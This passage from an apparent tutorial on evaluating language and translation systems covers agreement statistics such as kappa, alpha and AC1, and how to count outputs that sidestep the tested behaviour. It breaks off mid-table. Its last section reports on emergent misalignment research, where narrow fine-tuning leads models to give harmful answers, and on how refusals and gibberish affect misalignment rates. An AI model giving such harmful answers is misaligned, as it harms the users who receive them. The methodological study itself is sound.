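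Riley and colleagues faced the same problem with sentences from the same document. They used a permutation test, which randomly swaps the two systems' results many times and counts how often the gap is at least as large as the real one. To allow for the dependence, they swapped all the sentences of a document together. Swapping whole types of syntactic item in the 2017 data in the same way produces a gap at least as large as the real one about 9% of the time. Google's lead is therefore convincing for the ten constructions in the set, but much less convincing as evidence about other constructions.

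Pairing does not correct for contrast between neighbouring translations. If a poor translation makes the one beside it look better, the test counts that effect as a real difference between the systems.

### Judging only part of the material

Evaluators can also save work by having people judge only a sample. Krishna and colleagues tested this with their clause-by-clause judgements of long summaries. They kept a random share of each annotator's verdicts and recalculated the scores.

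When annotators judged only half the clauses, the ranking of summaries stayed close to the ranking from all the clauses. Kendall's tau between the two was 0.78 to 0.89 (95% interval), so about 89% to 95% of pairs of summaries stayed in the same order, ignoring ties. The paper's abstract gives only the upper figure, 0.89. The standard deviation between annotators rose by 30–40%, which would raise the full method's average from 7.8 points to 10 to 11, still below the 14.0 for whole-summary ratings. But when annotators judged 30% or less of a biomedical summary, their scores varied more than whole-summary ratings did.

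Each annotator judged a different random sample of clauses, which Krishna and colleagues found more accurate than giving everyone the same sample. One likely reason is that different samples cover more clauses. If three annotators each judge a different random half, only about one clause in eight goes unjudged, compared with half when they all judge the same sample.

Sampling works less well when errors are rare. If a summary has one unsupported clause, an annotator who judges half the clauses has a 50% chance of missing it. Krishna and colleagues acknowledged this limitation, but the systems they tested made so many errors that it hardly mattered.

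In a set like the 2017 one, where each output has only one question, an evaluator can sample either outputs or whole items. Drawing 216 of the 432 outputs at random would leave any two systems with only about 27 items in common, and annotators would still read nearly all the questions. Keeping all four outputs for 54 randomly chosen items also gives 216 verdicts, but every pair of systems would have all 54 items in common, and annotators would read only half the questions.

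## How is agreement measured?

Evaluators have several people judge the same outputs to see whether the verdicts depend on who is judging. The simplest check is to count matching verdicts. But people who answer at random also match some of the time, and very often when nearly all the answers are the same. Statisticians have proposed several corrections for these chance matches, which give almost the same result when annotators say yes about half the time. When a behaviour is rare, though, one correction can show excellent agreement and another almost none.

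### Counting matching verdicts

With two annotators, *raw agreement* is the share of outputs on which they gave the same verdict. With three or more, an evaluator can count whole groups or pairs. *Unanimity* is the share of outputs on which everyone gave the same verdict. *Pairwise agreement* is the share of pairs of annotators who match. If n annotators judge an output and x of them say yes, the share of matching pairs is

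[x(x − 1) + (n − x)(n − x − 1)] / [n(n − 1)]

and the evaluator averages this over all the outputs.

Unanimity depends heavily on the number of annotators. Two annotators who answered by tossing coins would agree on 50% of outputs, three would all agree on 25%, and five on about 6%. Pairwise agreement would be 50% in every case, so it is easier to compare between studies with different numbers of annotators.

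With three annotators and two possible answers, either all three pairs match or only one does, so

pairwise agreement = unanimity + (1 − unanimity) / 3

Isabelle and colleagues reported that all three of their annotators agreed on 89% of translations. If the annotators split two to one on the rest, one of the three possible pairs agreed on each of those, so pairwise agreement was 0.89 + 0.11/3, or about 93%.

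This calculation treats every verdict as yes or no, but the annotators could also answer "not applicable". A translation that received one "yes", one "no" and one "not applicable" would have no matching pairs, so pairwise agreement was between 89% and 93%. It was probably close to 93%, because Isabelle and colleagues say that translations rarely avoided the tested point.

### Correcting for luck

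The usual corrections all have the same form:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The corrections differ in how they calculate expected agreement. In the table below, p₁ is the share of outputs to which the first annotator says yes, p₂ is the same share for the second annotator, and p is the share of all verdicts that are yes.

| Measure | Expected agreement | Suitable for |
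|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) | Two annotators who judge all the same outputs |
| Fleiss' kappa | p² + (1 − p)² | Three or more annotators, with equally many verdicts on every output |
| Krippendorff's alpha | As for Fleiss' kappa, with a small-sample adjustment | Two or more annotators, with or without missing verdicts |
| Gwet's AC1 | 2p(1 − p) | Two or more annotators, with or without missing verdicts |
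| PABAK | 0.5 | Two or more annotators |

PABAK stands for prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa. With two possible answers, it is simply twice the raw agreement minus 1.

For the 2017 study, the four systems' success rates average 46%, so p is about 0.46. The expected agreement for Fleiss' kappa is 0.46² + 0.54², or 0.503, and kappa is (0.927 − 0.503) / (1 − 0.503), or about 0.85. The same steps give a kappa for each group of items.

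| Type of item | All three agree | Pairwise agreement | Share of yes | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morpho-syntactic | 94% | 96% | 42% | 0.92 |
| Lexico-syntactic | 94% | 96% | 51% | 0.92 |
| Syntactic | 81% | 87% | 45% | 0.74 |
| All items | 89% | 93% | 46% | 0.85 |

The syntactic items make up about a third of the set but about 29 of the roughly 46 translations the annotators disagreed on. This is possibly because syntactic questions often concern the arrangement of a whole clause, while a morpho-syntactic error shows in the form of a word.

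AC1 and PABAK also come to 0.85 for the full set, because the annotators said yes nearly half the time.

#### Annotators who say yes at different rates

Cohen's kappa calculates the agreement expected by chance from each annotator's own yes rate, while Fleiss' kappa uses their pooled rate. Suppose Anna and Ben judge 100 outputs. They both say yes to 30 and no to 50, and only Anna says yes to the other 20, so their raw agreement is 80%. Anna's yes rate is 50% and Ben's is 30%, which gives an expected agreement of 50% and a Cohen's kappa of 0.60. Their pooled rate of 40% gives an expected agreement of 52% and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.58. Cohen's kappa is slightly higher when one annotator says yes more often than the other.

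The pooled kappa for two people is called Scott's pi. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) shows that when no verdicts are missing, alpha differs from the pooled kappa only by its small-sample adjustment. For the 1,296 verdicts in the 2017 study, the adjustment would change the result by about 0.0001. Strictly, alpha for two annotators corresponds to Scott's pi, although the guide *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) equates alpha with Cohen's kappa.

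#### Missing verdicts

Larger studies often divide the work so that some outputs get three verdicts and others two. Alpha can use all of them. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla give these verdicts:

| Output | Anna | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Missing |
| 3 | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | No | No | No |

Alpha is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the expected disagreement:

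1. For an output with m verdicts, of which x are yes, calculate 2x(m − x) / (m − 1). This is 2 for the third output and 0 for the others.
2. Divide the total by the number of verdicts. The observed disagreement is 2/11, or 0.18.
3. Work out how often two verdicts drawn at random from the eleven would differ. Four are yes and seven are no, so the expected disagreement is (2 × 4 × 7) / (11 × 10), or 0.51.
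4. Alpha is 1 − 0.18/0.51, or about 0.64.

Krippendorff's alpha excludes any output with only one verdict, because there is no other verdict to compare it with. It works best when verdicts are missing because of how the evaluator assigned the outputs. If annotators skip the outputs they find difficult, alpha will overstate their consistency.

Alpha also depends on assumptions about the annotators. In *Beyond Correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) list Krippendorff's conditions for using it to measure reliability: annotators work independently from the same instructions, any annotator could replace any other, and nobody knows the correct answers in advance. They argue that a language model used as a judge does not meet the second condition. Its mistakes also tend to be systematic, whereas these measures were designed for random human error.

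### When nearly every answer is the same

Suppose Anna and Ben judge 100 outputs for a common behaviour and another 100 for a rare one, and agree on 96 in each set.

| | Common behaviour | Rare behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 48 | 1 |
| Both say no | 48 | 95 |
| Only Anna says yes | 2 | 2 |
| Only Ben says yes | 2 | 2 |
| Raw agreement | 96% | 96% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| PABAK | 0.92 | 0.92 |
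| AC1 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Agreement on yes | 96% | 33% |
| Agreement on no | 96% | 98% |

For the rare behaviour, each annotator says yes to 3% of outputs, so kappa's expected agreement is 0.03² + 0.97², or 94.2%. Observed agreement is 96%, which is 1.8 points higher out of a possible 5.8, so kappa is 1.8/5.8, or 0.31. AC1's expected agreement is 2 × 0.03 × 0.97, or 5.8%, so AC1 for the same verdicts is (0.96 − 0.058) / (1 − 0.058), or 0.96.

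The last two rows need no assumption about luck. *Agreement on yes* is the share of yes verdicts that the other annotator matched. If a is the number of outputs to which both say yes, d the number to which both say no, and b and c the two kinds of disagreement, then

agreement on yes = 2a / (2a + b + c)

agreement on no = 2d / (2d + b + c)

Anna and Ben gave six yes verdicts between them for the rare behaviour. The other annotator agreed with two of these verdicts and disagreed with four.

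These shares also make kappa easier to interpret. If Ben said yes to a random 3% of outputs, he would match 3% of Anna's yes verdicts, but he matched 33%. Correcting 33% for an expected 3% gives (0.333 − 0.03) / (1 − 0.03), which is 0.31 again. Correcting the agreement on no in the same way also gives 0.31. For the pooled version of kappa, both corrections always give the same value as kappa. When a behaviour is rare, kappa is therefore close to the agreement on yes, with a small reduction for chance.

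### High agreement and low kappa in recent studies

Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) built *PairPref*, a benchmark that tests whether AI assistants apply a user's stored preference only in suitable situations. Two annotators checked 400 of the test situations, judging, among other things, whether the user's request was natural and possible to answer. One annotator said yes 397 times and no three times. The other said yes 394 times and no six times, and they never said no to the same situation. They agreed on 97.75% of situations, just below the 97.77% expected by chance given their yes rates, so Cohen's kappa was −0.010. AC1 would be about 0.98.

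The same two people judged whether the stored preference should apply in each situation. Raw agreement was 99.25%, only 1.5 points higher, but kappa was 0.985. The benchmark pairs situations where the preference applies with situations where it does not, so both answers were common.

Cohen's kappa is undefined when both annotators give the same single answer to every item, and exactly 0 when only one of them varies their answer. Both annotators said that all 400 preferences were still valid, so expected agreement was 100% and the formula divided by zero. On another question, one annotator accepted all 200 pairs and the other accepted 199, so kappa was 0 although they disagreed on only one pair. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which had people check the steps of an automatic system for finding AI harms in social media comments, also reports kappas of 0.000 for this reason.

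Most papers publish only raw agreement and a coefficient, but for yes-or-no verdicts these are enough to estimate the missing details. For Fleiss' kappa or alpha,

2p(1 − p) = (1 − raw agreement) / (1 − coefficient)

Solving this for p gives the frequency of the rarer answer, which then gives the agreement on that answer. The estimates in the last two columns below come from this calculation, except those for *PairPref*, which come from its published counts. The other questions are from Ibrahim and colleagues' study of human-like chatbot behaviour and from *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?*, a study of cyberbullying by Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues (2026).

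| Question | Raw agreement | Kappa or alpha | Frequency of rarer answer | Agreement on rarer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the request natural and answerable? (*PairPref*) | 97.75% | −0.010 | 1% | 0% |
| Does the chatbot refer explicitly to a human–AI relationship? | 95.57% | 0.101 | About 3% | About 12% |
| Does it claim a personal history? | 87.45% | 0.616 | About 21% | About 70% |
| Does it show empathy? | 55.57% | 0.111 | About half | About 55% |
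| Does the conversation contain cyberbullying? | 85% | 0.509 | About 19% | About 60% |

Two behaviours can have almost identical alphas even when the verdicts behind them are very different, as with relationship references and empathy. Raters agreed that nearly all messages contained no reference to a relationship, but when one rater saw a reference, others rarely agreed. For empathy, raters disagreed about nearly half of all messages, only slightly less often than if they had tossed coins.

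Ibrahim and colleagues attribute low alphas, despite high raw agreement, partly to the imbalance between yes and no answers. Although they deliberately included extra examples of the rarer behaviours, only about 3% of the verdicts on relationship references were yes.

Kazemi and colleagues had three annotators judge 99 excerpts, some from teenagers' role-play and some written by language models. For the yes-or-no question about cyberbullying, kappa was 0.509 and PABAK was 0.704, which together imply that all three annotators agreed on 77 excerpts. The annotators also rated each excerpt's relevance to an assigned scenario from 1 to 5. For those ratings, kappa was 0.012, while a version of PABAK for ordered scales was 0.917. The researchers concluded that kappa was artificially low because most ratings were 4 or 5.

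Their explanation is plausible, but the two numbers still support different conclusions. The high PABAK supports the conclusion that annotators generally found the excerpts relevant. The low kappa means that their agreement on which excerpts deserved a 5 and which a 4 was no better than chance, so an evaluator could not rely on these ratings to pick out the less relevant excerpts.

*Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (Sumida, Saeki and colleagues, 2026) examines students' conversations with a voice-based AI companion. Three of its yes-or-no labels each had 98.2% raw agreement, but their kappas were 0.65 for whether the user asked about the AI, 0.13 for whether the user praised it, and 0.00 for whether the AI referred to a memory. A fourth label, for whether the user tested the AI's memory, had 99.6% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.00.

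The table's caption attributes these figures to two human annotators, but two people judging 150 messages cannot agree on exactly 99.6% of them, because a single disagreement lowers agreement to 99.3%. The figures fit three annotators, with agreement averaged over the three possible pairs. The third annotator was probably GPT-4.1, the language model whose labels the humans were checking.

Sumida and colleagues excluded the labels affected by rarity and reported an average kappa of 0.62 for "the remaining 8". However, their table marks five of the 14 labels as rare, which leaves nine, with an average kappa of 0.59. The average matches the published figure only if the label for open-ended follow-up questions is also excluded. That label had a kappa of 0.34 and raw agreement of 46%, which rarity cannot explain. The average kappa across all 14 labels is 0.41.

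### Does kappa mislead?

Critics of kappa object to how it estimates the agreement expected by luck. In the rare-behaviour example, Anna and Ben may have said no to 95 outputs because they read them and correctly saw nothing, but kappa still counts almost all of that agreement as expected by luck. Zec and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, describe the resulting low values as a paradox and present AC1 as an alternative. The statistician Kilem Gwet, who invented AC1, argued that the agreement expected by luck should never exceed 0.5, and AC1's formula keeps it within that limit.

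Lu and colleagues argued instead, when discussing their own negative kappa, that agreement on the common answer is weak evidence about the rare one. Menzner and Leidner cite a related argument by the statisticians Vach and Gerke that replacing kappa with AC1 changes what is measured and does not repair kappa.

When a behaviour is rare, AC1 can be high even if annotators answer at random. Suppose Anna and Ben never read the outputs, and each says yes to a random 3% of them. They would agree on about 94% of the outputs, giving a kappa of about 0, a PABAK of 0.88 and an AC1 of 0.94. In the earlier example, they matched on the rare answer far more often than random annotators would, but AC1 was only slightly higher, at 0.96.

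Critics are right, though, that kappa depends on more than the annotators' skill. Suppose Anna and Ben each detect the behaviour in 90% of the outputs that contain it, wrongly report it in 2% of the others, and make their mistakes independently. Their skill is the same in both columns below.

| | Behaviour in half the outputs | Behaviour in 3% of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 89% | 96% |
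| Kappa | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| AC1 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Agreement on yes | 88% | 53% |
| Agreement on no | 90% | 98% |

When fewer outputs contain the behaviour, kappa falls and AC1 rises, even if the annotators are no better or worse. This is a good reason not to compare kappas from samples with very different shares of yes, but AC1 is no more stable. Agreement on yes also falls, but for a real reason. False alarms make up more of the yes verdicts, and the other annotator seldom repeats the same false alarm.

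Which result matters depends on what the evaluator wants to conclude. If a developer reports that its chatbot broke a rule in 3% of conversations, the finding depends entirely on those few yes verdicts, and a kappa of 0.31 is a good reason to doubt it. In other work, confirming that something is absent is valuable. Menzner and Leidner give the example of aircraft engineers with a checklist of possible defects, who should leave nearly all the boxes empty. When the engineers agree that a defect is absent, their agreement is useful evidence, provided they actually inspected each part.

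A low kappa also doesn't prove that annotators are bad at recognising rare cases, because there may be too few such cases to tell. In the rare-behaviour example, kappa would fall from 0.31 to −0.02 if one annotator had said no to the only output that both marked yes. It would rise to 0.56 if the annotator who said no to one of the four disputed outputs had said yes. In the common-behaviour example, one changed verdict moves kappa by only about 0.02.

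### Conventional thresholds

Many papers translate agreement coefficients into words. The best-known scale comes from the statisticians Landis and Koch, who published it in 1977:

| Kappa | Landis and Koch's description |
|---|---|
| 0.00 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1.00 | Almost perfect |

According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged these divisions were arbitrary but still recommended them as a guide.

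Other authors use different thresholds. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes values above 0.6 as generally acceptable and values above 0.8 as strong, but gives no reason for either threshold. Ibrahim and colleagues use a stricter scale on which anything below 0.67 is poor. They describe their 13 alphas as ranging from poor to moderate, but the highest is 0.616, so all are poor on that scale. A coefficient of 0.65 would be substantial, acceptable or poor, depending on which of these three scales the reader used.

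The thresholds are also the same however common the behaviour is. Anna and Ben's agreement in the last example would be substantial in one sample and moderate in the other, although they judged equally well in both. An evaluator can also get a better description by switching coefficients. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), one pair of clinicians had a kappa of 0.565 for diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder, which is moderate on Landis and Koch's scale. Their AC1 for the same diagnoses was 0.757, which is substantial. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against using the scale for AC1, because values of AC1 and kappa are not comparable.

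James notes that researchers have proposed comparing agreement with the result of repeating the annotation, rather than with a universal cut-off. This would at least account for the difficulty of the task. The agreement needed also depends on the result it has to support, because annotator errors that hardly matter for a 20-point gap between two systems could easily reverse a 1-point gap.

### What to report

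The full set of counts is the most useful thing to publish. For two annotators, this means four numbers: how often both said yes, both said no, only the first said yes, and only the second said yes. For three annotators, an evaluator can report how many outputs received zero, one, two and three yes verdicts, along with each annotator's yes rate, which would show any difference in strictness. Readers can then calculate whichever coefficient they prefer.

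Studies should report agreement on yes and agreement on no separately, because a single coefficient doesn't show which answer annotators gave less consistently. For the 2017 study, the two figures come to about 92% and 93%, so the annotators were about equally consistent in recognising successes and failures.

If the evaluator also reports a coefficient, it is best to choose it before seeing the results. Menzner and Leidner warn against picking whichever one is most favourable, and recommend reporting at least one alternative to show how much the choice matters. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, a 2026 study of language models as safety judges, reports raw agreement alongside alpha and kappa because almost all the answers to some of its questions were "no".

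Evaluators who ask several yes-or-no questions should report agreement separately for each one. Menzner and Leidner show that when an evaluator averages the observed and expected agreement over the questions and then calculates one kappa, each question gets a weight of 2p(1 − p), where p is its share of yes verdicts. A question about a common behaviour, with 50% yes verdicts, counts almost nine times as much as one about a rare behaviour, with 3%. If kappa is 0.90 for the common behaviour and 0.31 for the rare one, the combined kappa is 0.84, which almost hides the low agreement on the rare one. AC1 instead gives the rare behaviour more weight.

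Finally, every agreement figure needs a confidence interval. One way to calculate it is a bootstrap, in which a program resamples the original outputs thousands of times, allowing repeats, and recalculates the coefficient each time. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. For Anna and Ben's common behaviour, the interval for kappa runs from about 0.84 to 0.98. For the rare behaviour, it runs from just below 0 to about 0.8, so 100 outputs are too few to show whether the two agree well or no better than chance.

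The program should draw related outputs together. Lu and colleagues resampled whole pairs of situations because two situations that share a preference and a request are not independent. Their kappa of 0.985 had an interval of 0.965 to 1.000. For the 2017 study, treating all 432 translations as independent would give an interval of roughly 0.81 to 0.89. Drawing whole sentences, each with its four translations, would probably widen that interval, since a question that is hard to answer for one translation may also be hard for the others.

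When the interval for a rare behaviour is wide, annotators usually need to judge more examples of it. If 3% of outputs contain the behaviour, an evaluator would need about 1,700 randomly chosen outputs to get 50 examples. Fewer outputs are needed if the evaluator selects ones that are likely to contain the behaviour, as Ibrahim and colleagues did. But this changes the share of yes verdicts, so the raw agreement and kappa from such a sample do not apply to ordinary outputs, and the evaluator should report how the outputs were selected.

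## What should be done with outputs that avoid the tested behaviour?

A *sidestepping output* avoids the situation in which the tested behaviour could succeed or fail, so annotators have nothing to judge. For example, suppose an item tests whether a system puts the adverb in the right place when it translates "She often arrives late" into French. If the system writes "Ses retards sont fréquents" (roughly, "Her late arrivals are frequent"), annotators cannot check the adverb's position because the translation uses an adjective instead.

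Evaluators can count outputs that avoid the tested behaviour as successes, count them as failures, or exclude them from the success rate. This choice can change which of two systems scores higher.

### The "not applicable" rule in the 2017 study

Isabelle and colleagues' example of a translation that annotators should not judge avoids the tested behaviour in the same way, by using an adjective in place of an adverb. Annotators had to answer "not applicable" for all such translations, correct or not, and for no others.

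If an output contains no adverb, neither yes nor no is accurate, because the system has neither placed an adverb correctly nor misplaced one. The output doesn't show whether the system can place adverbs correctly.

Telling annotators to ignore correctness keeps overall quality out of the score. If they chose "not applicable" for good rephrasings and "no" for bad ones, a system could lose points on adverbs because of a badly chosen noun. But under this rule, annotators also choose "not applicable" for translations so garbled that the tested phenomenon has disappeared. If the evaluator excludes every "not applicable" output, a system that returned nonsense for all the hard sentences would be scored only on the easy ones.

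An output that avoids the tested behaviour can be hard to tell from a success. Three items test whether a system adds the verb "faire" ("to make") where French needs it, as in "faire pousser des fleurs" (literally "to make flowers grow"). For one of them, "She likes to grow flowers", the researchers' neural system used "cultiver" ("to cultivate"), which needs no "faire". At least two annotators said yes, probably because the question was only whether the French rendered the verb correctly. This was the system's only success on the three items, giving it a 33% success rate. If the annotators had called it not applicable, the system would have had no successes in two attempts.

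Sidesteps can also look like failures. The sentence "It is unfortunate that he is not coming either" tests whether a system puts the French verb for "coming" in the subjunctive. The neural system left that verb out and wrote "qu'il ne soit pas non plus", roughly "that he is not either". "Soit" is the subjunctive of "to be". The paper marks this translation with a cross, which means fewer than two annotators said yes. The cross does not show whether the others said no or "not applicable".

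### How the 2017 and 2018 studies counted sidesteps

In their detailed results by item type, Isabelle and colleagues counted a translation as a success if at least two annotators said yes, and as a failure otherwise. A translation that all three annotators considered not applicable therefore lowered the score as much as one that all three rejected.

The overall success rates are the number of yes verdicts divided by "total judgments". The paper does not specify whether that total includes abstentions, and the published percentages don't settle the question. If the total included every judgement, the results for the three groups of items would imply overall rates of 32% for the first phrase-based system and at least 33% for the second, but the paper reports 31% and 32%. Leaving out abstentions could explain the difference, because groups with more abstentions would then have less weight, but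 so could a small error in the table.

In their French–English follow-up, Isabelle and Kuhn describe only yes and no as possible answers, so their evaluators had to count any sidestep as one or the other. One of their printed examples may be such a case. The system translated "Je le suppose" as "I'm guessing", which is natural English but has no word for the pronoun "le". The reference translation, "I suppose so", translates it as "so". The question was whether the pronoun was correctly translated, and the published answer is no. The "cultiver" translation passed, although it also avoided the tested difficulty in a natural way. Without a clear rule, whether a sidestep helps or hurts a system can depend on the wording of the question.

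### A ranking that depends on the counting rule

Suppose two systems each translate the same 100 items.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 60 | 66 |
| Failures | 20 | 32 |
| Sidesteps | 20 | 2 |
| Success rate, sidesteps excluded | 75% | 67% |
| Success rate, sidesteps counted as failures | 60% | 66% |
| Success rate, sidesteps counted as successes | 80% | 68% |

System A leads by 8 points if the evaluator excludes sidesteps, but trails by 6 points if they count as failures. Both calculations are correct. A got the tested construction right in 75% of the outputs where it produced the construction, but in only 60% of all its outputs.

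Counting sidesteps as failures can penalise a good system, because skilled human translators often rephrase sentences too. If the aim is only to avoid a certain error, such as a misplaced adverb, it makes sense to count a translation that leaves out the adverb as a success.

An evaluator may instead want to know which system would do better if neither could sidestep. Let *s* be the success rate that both systems would have had on the items they sidestepped. A would then have 60 + 20*s* successes and B would have 66 + 2*s*, so A would be ahead if *s* were more than one third. One third is far below the 75% A achieved on the other items, but the sidestepped items may have been much harder.

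### When a system avoids the hard cases

Excluding sidesteps can reward a system for avoiding difficult items. Suppose that 70 of 100 items are easy and 30 are hard, and that systems C and D each succeed on 90% of the easy items and 30% of the hard items they attempt. C attempts everything and has 63 + 9 = 72 successes, a rate of 72%. D sidesteps 20 of the hard items and has 63 + 3 = 66 successes in 80 attempts, a rate of 82.5%. D scores 10.5 points higher even though it is no better at the tested behaviour.

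One remedy is to compare the systems only on items that both attempted. C would also be expected to get 66 of D's 80 items right, so the difference disappears. However, a score of 82.5% still overstates how well either system would do on the full set. The comparison would still favour D if the items it avoided were hard for D but not for C.

A similar problem can arise when the question itself applies to only some outputs. One criterion in *VABench*, which tests AI models that control robot arms, is whether the model noticed its own errors. Annotators could judge this only if they saw an error, so the researchers excluded 336 of 3,360 recorded attempts. The rates for three of the models were close:

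| Model | Tasks completed | Errors noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-max | 53.9% | 73.6% |
| Opus-5 | 52.9% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 23.1% | 72.6% |

The similar rates for noticing errors do not necessarily mean that the models are equally good at noticing them. A model that completes more tasks may make fewer obvious errors, and its remaining errors may be harder to notice.

*VABench* treats a missing opportunity differently for another criterion, which is careful analysis just before the robot touches an object. If the robot never gets close enough, the model receives a 0. The two rules are compatible because never reaching the object is a failure by the model, whereas making no errors is not. An evaluator can apply the same reasoning to other tests by asking why the tested situation did not arise.

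### What to report

A single success rate hides how many sidesteps there were. With S successes, F failures and N sidesteps, an evaluator can report:

- **Applicable share:** (S + F) / (S + F + N)
- **Success rate among applicable outputs:** S / (S + F)
- **Lower bound:** S / (S + F + N)
- **Upper bound:** (S + N) / (S + F + N)

The lower bound is the success rate if every sidestep is counted as a failure, and the upper bound is the rate if every sidestep is counted as a success. The difference between them equals the share of outputs that sidestep the tested behaviour.

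| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable share | 80% | 98% |
| Success rate among applicable outputs | 75% | 67% |
| Lower and upper bounds | 60% to 80% | 66% to 68% |

B's whole range lies inside A's, so these results cannot show which system would do better if neither could sidestep. The bounds also leave out sampling error, so with only 100 items, each system needs a confidence interval.

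A pilot can reduce the number of outputs that avoid the tested behaviour. If several systems avoid the same construction, the source sentence probably has a natural alternative translation, and the evaluator can look for a sentence that doesn't. The instructions should also state whether a translation like "cultiver" counts.

### Tests that grade non-answers separately

Question-answering tests face the same problem when a model declines to answer. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) has 817 questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. An answer counted as true if it asserted nothing false, so "I have no comment" and "You smash a mirror" both counted as true. Even "No", as an answer to why veins appear blue, scored just high enough to count as true.

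Under this definition, a model that always said "No comment" would be perfectly truthful. Lin and colleagues therefore also judged whether each answer was informative, and reported the share of answers that were both true and informative. The table compares the smallest and largest models in the four families they tested.

| Model family | True, smallest | True, largest | True and informative, smallest | True and informative, largest |
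|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 37.0% | 20.4% | 14.2% | 18.2% |
| GPT-Neo/J | 43.6% | 26.8% | 10.3% | 18.2% |
| GPT-2 | 35.4% | 29.3% | 12.4% | 20.8% |
| UnifiedQA | 58.0% | 54.0% | 8.0% | 19.1% |

In every family, the smallest model gave more true answers than the largest, but fewer that were both true and informative. If uninformative answers are excluded from the total instead, the smallest and largest GPT-3 models are almost level, with 20% and 19% of their remaining answers true, and the largest model does better in the other three families.

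The main finding, that larger models were generally less truthful, therefore depends partly on how the paper counts uninformative answers. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version of the test, in which they did not write their own answers, so the counting rule cannot be the whole explanation.

The counting rule also affects how much a prompt seems to help. Instructing the largest GPT-3 model to be truthful raised its share of true answers from 20.4% to 58.1%. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%, so nearly all of the increase in true answers came from uninformative ones.

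#### Correct, incorrect or not attempted

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A response is "not attempted" if it neither gives the full reference answer nor contradicts it. For example, if the question asks who scored in a football match, a response that suggests looking it up online counts as not attempted. A response that names the right player but adds that another may also have scored counts as incorrect, even if it expresses uncertainty.

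Two of the models they tested show why the third category matters.

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 38.2% | 28.9% |
| Incorrect | 60.8% | 36.1% |
| Not attempted | 1.0% | 35.0% |
| Correct among attempted | 38.6% | 44.5% |
| F-score | 38.4 | 35.0 |

GPT-4o answered more questions correctly, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right more often when it gave an answer. (The paper prints 38.0% for GPT-4o's correct answers among those attempted. That must be an error, because the rate cannot be lower than the share correct among all questions. The 38.6% here follows from the other figures.)

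The F-score combines the share correct among all questions with the share correct among attempted ones by taking their harmonic mean. With n questions, a attempts and c correct answers, it equals

2c / (n + a)

An extra guess adds 1 to the F-score's denominator and, if it is right, 2 to the numerator. So guessing raises the score on average whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current score. For GPT-4o, a guess with a 20% chance of being right would raise the score on average.

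Wei and colleagues pointed out that the F-score encourages guessing. They suggested instead giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for no attempt and −p for a wrong answer. With this scoring, GPT-4o leads Claude 3.5 Sonnet only if p is below about 0.38. The evaluator has to decide how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, which depends on what people will use the model for.

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) is a cleaner set of 1,000 questions based on SimpleQA. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best F-score at the time, 55.6. If the formula is the same as SimpleQA's, a model could get this score by attempting every question and answering 55.6% correctly, or by attempting only half and answering 83% of those correctly. Readers need the separate shares of correct, incorrect and unattempted questions to know which happened.

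#### Asking whether the question applies first

Another solution is to ask annotators two questions in sequence. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) sets out a method for judging whether a source supports what a system has written. Annotators first see the output and any preceding context, but not the source, and say whether they can interpret the output. If they can, they see the source and say whether it supports everything in the output.

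Suppose the output is "He won it twice", and nothing before it explains who won what. Annotators who can already see the source might fill in the missing names and call the output clear. The researchers found that hiding the source was crucial for making annotators strict at this stage.

Annotators could also flag an example, which excluded it from both scores, and the researchers reported the share of flagged examples separately.

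An evaluator who uses a two-step method has to say which outputs the rate from the second step covers. If annotators can interpret 90% of outputs and judge 80% of those to be supported, 72% of all outputs are both interpretable and supported.

### Refusals and incoherent answers in safety tests

In safety tests, a yes often means a violation, so including outputs that avoid the tested behaviour in the denominator lowers the violation rate and makes the system look better.

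This question matters in research on emergent misalignment. There, training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes it to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The training can also make some answers incoherent. In a common method, a language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment with human values. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment.

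According to *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the coherence cut-off prevents gibberish and refusals from counting as harmful. It probably works better against gibberish than against refusals, because the scoring instructions describe a coherent answer as clear, relevant and well structured, and a polite refusal can be all three.

The cut-off also does not determine whether incoherent answers stay in the denominator. *Position* (2026), a critique of research methods in this field, includes an experiment with two training datasets, one about aesthetic preferences and one about scatological ones. The researchers collected 1,200 answers for each.

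| | Aesthetic | Scatological |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent answers | 918 | 1,039 |
| Misaligned answers | 54 | 47 |
| Misaligned, share of coherent answers | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| Misaligned, share of all answers | 4.5% | 3.9% |
| Upper bound | 28.0% | 17.3% |

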